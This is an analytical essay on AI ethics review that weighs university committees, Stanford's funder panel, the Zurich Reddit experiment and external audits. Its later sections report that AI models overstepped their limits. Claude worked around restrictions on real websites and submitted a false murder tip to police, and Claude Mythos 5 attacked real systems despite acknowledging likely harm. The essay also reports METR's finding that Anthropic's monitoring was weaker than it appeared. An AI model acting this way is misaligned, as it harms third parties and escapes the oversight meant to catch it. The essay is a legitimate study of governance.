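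Even a proven motive would not show that a warning is false. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, and sometimes the drug does work. The same problem affects Kherroubi Garcia's treatment of Huang, who sells chips and plays down the danger of AI, while Anthropic sells models and emphasises it. Kherroubi Garcia has reason to distrust both, but that gives him no way to tell which is closer to the truth.

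Not everyone who gives these warnings sells AI. Kherroubi Garcia quotes the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which asked all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute had no product to promote, and asking developers to stop does little to present them as trusted guardians. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, also warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated, as Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

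### What outside tests of Mythos found

Mythos is a good test of his argument because outsiders examined Anthropic's claims. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* in April, weeks before his June column. The institute had Mythos attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. But the network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target.

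Three days after the column, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic had claimed a leap in finding software flaws and in writing exploits, which use those flaws to break in. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% range of three to 13 months ahead.

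The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, after Project Glasswing began, reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 average. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. When the maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, tried Mythos, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and thinks its practical advantages are probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter.

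Other companies have since caught up. OpenAI reports that its later model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the tests in Epoch AI's review, and reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity risk.

So Anthropic was right about one skill and may have overstated the other. Anyone who either believed the whole announcement or dismissed it as marketing would have missed this. The AI Security Institute's results were the kind of independent research Kherroubi Garcia recommends, but he doesn't mention them in the column.

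His argument does support the more modest conclusion that company statements need independent checking. This is hard because companies control access to their unreleased models, and Epoch AI had to take some of its figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. He also has a point about authority. Anthropic may be right that a model is dangerous, but that doesn't mean the company alone should decide who gets to use it.

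### Scientific AI and commercial chatbots

In his April 2026 *Tech Futures* column, Kherroubi Garcia praises the use of AI in science, from early programs for medical diagnosis to Google DeepMind's work on predicting protein shapes. He contrasts these tools with commercial chatbots, which he says make it easy to produce huge quantities of poor text. Volunteers at the English Wikipedia have had to remove fake citations and whole articles about fortresses that never existed. In March 2026, they voted to ban AI-generated text, with exceptions for translation and light copyediting.

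Kherroubi Garcia describes commercial language models as "a far cry" from the AI used in the life sciences. That distinction is now harder to draw, because in November 2026 OpenAI showed in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design proteins using reasoning and code. The Chinese news outlet Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in the first round of laboratory tests, 35 of 322 small proteins (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets. Specialised models still supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. The developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported a 19% success rate in their original paper. In a second round, also reported by Phoenix Technology, GPT-6 redesigned the binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions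 worked.

Kherroubi Garcia's worry about Wikipedia applies whichever kind of model people use. OpenAI had a laboratory test its protein designs, and most of the first batch failed. But people can add AI-generated text to Wikipedia without checking it, and unpaid editors have to find the mistakes.

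## Where other reformers disagree and what the evidence shows

Researchers in Sydney, Oxford and Stanford have each studied how universities review AI research, and none wants to abolish existing ethics committees. They disagree about how much the committees need to change and whether the same people should also judge harm to society. Recent cases at the University of Zurich and at Anthropic raise the harder problem of whether a committee can restrain the people it reviews.

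### How much committees need to change

The best case for leaving committees mostly as they are comes from a study at the University of Technology Sydney. Knight, Shibani and Vincent (2024), in *Ethical AI governance*, searched the university's ethics applications since 2015 for projects involving AI. They obtained 11 applications, interviewed five of the researchers, and recorded the guidance those researchers had used.

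The researchers relied on Australia's national statement on research ethics, the committee's own process, and advice from colleagues. AI-specific principles came up only once, although an earlier review had counted 84 sets of them. One researcher needed video of a physical site and had to answer whether the people there had consented to appear in it. The team instead used footage that someone else had filtered to remove the people. The researcher would have chosen different camera positions, but the project went ahead. Another interviewee said the process made people "stop and think", and wanted companies to have AI ethics committees too. But a third said that following the university's data rules involved no ethical decision.

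Knight and colleagues conclude that existing committees can support ethical thinking about AI research, and that any new guidance should become part of the present system. This is close to Kherroubi Garcia's view that there is no need to reinvent the wheel. But the study is very small, and only two of the five interviewees were building AI tools. Another was interviewing developers about how they avoid bias, which is ordinary human-subjects research. The study also covers only projects that applied for review, so it would miss a team that downloads thousands of photographs and never contacts the committee. Projects of that kind were the main concern of the 2022 report. The interviewees also doubted that existing guidance dealt well with long-range effects or the reuse of old data.

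Oxford wants to change more. Its central ethics committee began reviewing its policies in 2023 because a growing number of projects used or developed AI. In March 2024 it helped organise a half-day workshop for committee members and researchers, eight of whom prepared comments in advance. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025), who all took part, describe the results in *Ethics Review of AI research*.

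The participants generally agreed that the usual ethical principles still apply to AI and that committees are a good basis for reviewing it. They were more worried about speed, because a team might get approval for one AI technique and find a better one before the study starts, and the committee may be too slow to deal with the change. The workshop led to seven recommendations, including a panel of specialists to advise committees, a register of AI studies, training for members, and a trial of "rolling review" for projects likely to change a lot. Oxford is setting up the panel and the register, and is monitoring applications to see whether rolling review would help.

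Some workshop participants worried that committees might treat every AI project as dangerous. An AI tool for diagnosing patients probably needs a full review, but a team that uses a model to turn its findings into artwork may not. Oxford therefore plans to work out which types of AI research are high-risk, though the workshop did not produce the criteria.

In practice, Sydney and Oxford are fairly close, since both would build on their existing committees. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Oxford's committee read *Looking before we leap* and the Turing Institute's ethics policy before the workshop and so did not reach similar ideas independently. Both groups also mostly collected the opinions of people who already take part in ethics review, and neither measured whether a committee notices more problems after it changes.

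That would not be very hard to test. The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partners wrote six mock research proposals for training. Someone could give them to several ordinary committees and several with specialist advisers, then compare the risks each group finds. Until someone does this, nobody will know how much Oxford's changes help, but they seem worth trying because they address the real problem of projects changing after approval.

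### Who should judge harm to society

The 2022 report recommended that researchers include a societal impact statement in their ethics applications. In the United States, this conflicts with federal rules, under which review boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as its effects on public policy. Stanford University therefore reviews grant proposals separately, through the Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR*.

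Researchers who apply to Stanford's AI institute for a grant must also submit a short statement describing the risks to society, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world, and what they will do about those risks. The institute judges the science first and forwards the proposals it wants to fund to a review panel. At least two professors from different fields read each one, and the full panel discusses the most worrying. The panel either recommends the project for funding or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once. The institute makes the final decision.

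One team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The researchers agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, test it with diverse groups of students, and consult experts on educational equality.

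Other commitments were weaker. A different team was developing a way to detect stress at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. After two rounds of discussion, the researchers promised to explain the privacy protections in all their papers, and the panel approved the project. These explanations might influence other scientists, but they would do little to stop an employer from leaving the protections out.

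In its first year, the panel asked for responses from the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. For 26 of the small projects, panel members raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. This finding is probably the best evidence that the review adds something, because it doesn't depend on whether the researchers liked the review.

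The survey results are less solid. The finding that review influenced 58% of projects comes only from the small grants, and researchers from 12 of those 35 projects did not answer. Bernstein and colleagues also interviewed 16 researchers, four of whom could name a specific change to their project. One team had decided to make privacy its main research question. Another researcher said the panel's comments were about data collection, which was already finished. A few people had applied for the grants partly because of the ethics review, so they may have been unusually keen on it. Of those surveyed, 73% thought the process made public criticism of their project less likely, which is useful to researchers even if the process protects no one else.

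Stanford has kept the process going. In a letter to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals by November 2024, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million in funding. Reviewers found a risk of bias in 80% of the projects and a risk of deliberate misuse in 61%. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call, which closed in August, still requires a one-page ethics statement and lists the panel's recommendations among its selection criteria. Researchers must submit a final report on their findings and the project's impact, but the call does not mention any check on whether they kept their ethical commitments.

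The main objection is that more ethics governance adds work. COGR, an association of American research institutions, made this argument when the National Science Foundation asked for advice on adding social and ethical risks to its grant reviews. Its *Response to NSF RFI on CHIPS and Science Act, Section 10343* (2024) warns against "yet another layer of potentially duplicative and burdensome review". COGR says researchers cannot predict how an unknown wrongdoer will use basic science, and that more regulation could push the best scientists into private companies, which have fewer rules. It would ask for detailed assessments only in high-risk programmes.

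Stanford's experience partly supports this. Many researchers filled their statements with matters that the ordinary review board already handles, such as participants' consent. One engineer went through several rounds of questions and said it felt like "busy work" that was never going to change the study. Bernstein and colleagues also say a panel of professors could not handle 100 or 400 proposals in the same way as 40, though they think other staff could sort the applications first and spare the professors about half of them. Ordinary ethics committees, which rely mostly on volunteers, would have even more trouble taking on the extra work.

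The complaint about prediction is only partly right. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, chaired a panel on *Looking before we leap* in January 2023 and asked whether anyone could have foreseen the ethical effects of the web when it was first proposed. Probably no one could have, but some dangers are much easier to foresee. One Stanford team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals were toxic. While filling in the ethics form, the researchers realised that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. The review panel asked for stronger safeguards than the team had offered, and the researchers consulted policymakers and companies, then voluntarily returned for more advice.

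A funder's panel also has an advantage over an ordinary committee because it reviews projects that use only public data. Stanford's AI institute controls the money much as SAIL in Wales controls its health records. Conferences have some power too, but they use it after researchers have already chosen their data and built the model. NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021, and ICLR, another large AI conference, screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026).

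Oxford's workshop also found social and environmental effects harder to turn into instructions for a committee, and suggested that funders and data providers might be better placed to judge them. This seems sensible where a university's committee is already overworked, but it leaves out anyone who doesn't need the grant. Bernstein and colleagues even rely on this when they defend the process against the charge that it threatens academic freedom, saying that researchers who dislike the panel's advice can look for money elsewhere.

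### Whether a committee can restrain researchers

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how persuasive a language model was by having it write replies on r/ChangeMyView, a forum on the discussion site Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers did not tell the forum's users about the experiment. Some of the accounts they used claimed to belong to a Black man or a survivor of sexual assault, as a moderator told Retraction Watch in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

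The faculty's ethics committee warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It said that participants should be informed as much as possible and that the researchers should fully comply with the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead without following this advice. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's assessments were recommendations and not legally binding (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*).

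The researchers had a strong scientific reason for some secrecy, since people who know they are arguing with a machine may react differently. But they could have studied persuasion in other ways. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed to it. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist who advises the Swiss government, said that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers must tell them about the risks, even when those are low.

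After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, as Retraction Watch reported in *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The university also began an internal investigation. A data protection official told SWI swissinfo.ch that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of users. The committee said it would review projects more strictly and consult online communities before experiments on their platforms. These changes should help, but the most obvious weakness was that the committee's advice was not binding, and the university did not say it would change that.

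The Zurich case supports one part of Kherroubi Garcia's argument, because an ordinary committee with no special theory of AI identified the two things that later caused the scandal. But the case weakens the argument for relying on committees that can only advise. The researchers already had the right advice and ignored it, so more training or specialist members would have made little difference.

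This problem is worse in companies, because they usually choose whether to have a committee and what it can do. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind joined Kherroubi Garcia on the January 2023 panel. *AI Ethics*, a summary of the event by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists the panellists' priorities for the next six months without saying who suggested what. The priorities included speaking more directly to researchers, writing about possible social effects, sharing case studies within the industry, and seeking independent advice. A company could do all of these voluntarily and remain free to overrule its reviewers.

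### Anthropic's website incidents

Kherroubi Garcia developed his case for ethics committees before companies routinely let AI models act on real websites. Applying it to Anthropic's recent accidents therefore tests his argument outside the setting in which he developed it, and not all of the resulting conclusions should be credited to him or blamed on him.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described accidents in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites. Most often, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.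 The police said the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip was "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

A committee that reviewed the plan for such a test could have asked whether the model needed the live internet or could use a copy of the site, whether it could submit forms that a real person would read, and who would check the logs and how soon. The question about the logs might have shortened the two-month delay, and the others might have prevented the false tip. Reviewers could have asked all of these questions without knowing that Claude would invent information about a murder.

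An earlier set of accidents fits this even better. In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test connected to the internet, Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An independent reviewer who asked both sides to confirm the setup in writing might well have caught the mistake.

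But the setup was only part of the problem. Anthropic later altered the record of one test to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged that real harm was more likely and attacked anyway. A committee reading a proposal could not have known this, and Anthropic learned it only by running more experiments. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

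A traditional ethics committee would probably have considered these tests outside its remit because they had no participants in the usual sense. The Turing Institute's broader policy would be a better model, but even that would not cover employees who use Claude for everyday work, since they are not proposing a research project. A company that runs huge numbers of tests also cannot send each one to a panel of volunteers. It could more realistically set rules for whole categories, such as any test with access to live websites, and require review when a team wants an exception.

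### What external audits can add

An external audit, in which an outside body examines a company's safety practices, is a better way to find problems that affect many projects, such as slow monitoring. Unlike a committee approving a proposal, an auditor can look at what happened over several months, including in the company's everyday use of its models.

Similarly, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR said its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".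 Based partly on examples that Anthropic shared with it but left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

This strongly supports Kherroubi Garcia's other claim, that people need independent research on AI companies. Anyone relying on the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was. Still, METR could see only what Anthropic showed it, and it had no more power to make the company change than Zurich's committee had over the researchers.

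Governments are starting to make audits more regular. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. The White House is moving faster, but with voluntary commitments. In December 2026 it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

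Audits would be a poor replacement for project review. The University of Zurich might have learned from an annual audit that researchers were ignoring its ethics committee, but only after they had deceived people on Reddit. Auditors of AI companies will also probably focus on large dangers such as cyberattacks, and may never check whether people in a small study understood what they had agreed to, which ethics committees already do fairly well.

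Ethics review and auditing could work together if a company let its reviewers stop a test and an auditor later checked whether anyone had overruled them. The auditor would need access to the refused proposals as well as the approved ones. It would also need some protection from the company that hired it, since a company that can replace its auditor every year can easily avoid a critical one.
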